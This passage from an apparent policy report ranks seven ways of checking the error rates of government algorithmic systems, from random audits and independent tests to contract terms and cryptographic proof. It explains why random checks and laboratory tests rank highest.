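| 1 | Random checks with full follow-up | Error rates for US tax audits and Swedish benefit checks, and a baseline for Rotterdam's model |
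| 2 | Independent tests on known cases | Bias in British face searches, measured at each threshold |
| 3 | Auditors with legal access who publish figures | New York's 13%, Chicago's 9% and the Patriot's 9% |
| 4 | Outsiders' tests on the agency's data | Detailed results from a few willing agencies |
| 5 | Contract targets, audit rights and expiry | New York deducted fees, but for missing a flawed target |
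| 6 | Disclosure and self-certification | Many documents, few error rates |
| 7 | Cryptographic proof | No results yet from a government AI system |

The first two methods rank close together. Laboratory tests have better ground truth, but random checks measure the system with the agency's own cases and settings, where most of the sales claims failed. Auditors come third because they usually depend on the agency's records of what happened, which may be as poor as Chicago's. Auditors who could order random checks would have the advantages of both methods.

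Contract terms rank low because few agencies have tried good ones, and they may deserve a higher rank once more agencies have tried them. They cost much less than any method above them in the table, and a buyer that leaves them out may later have no right to run the other tests.
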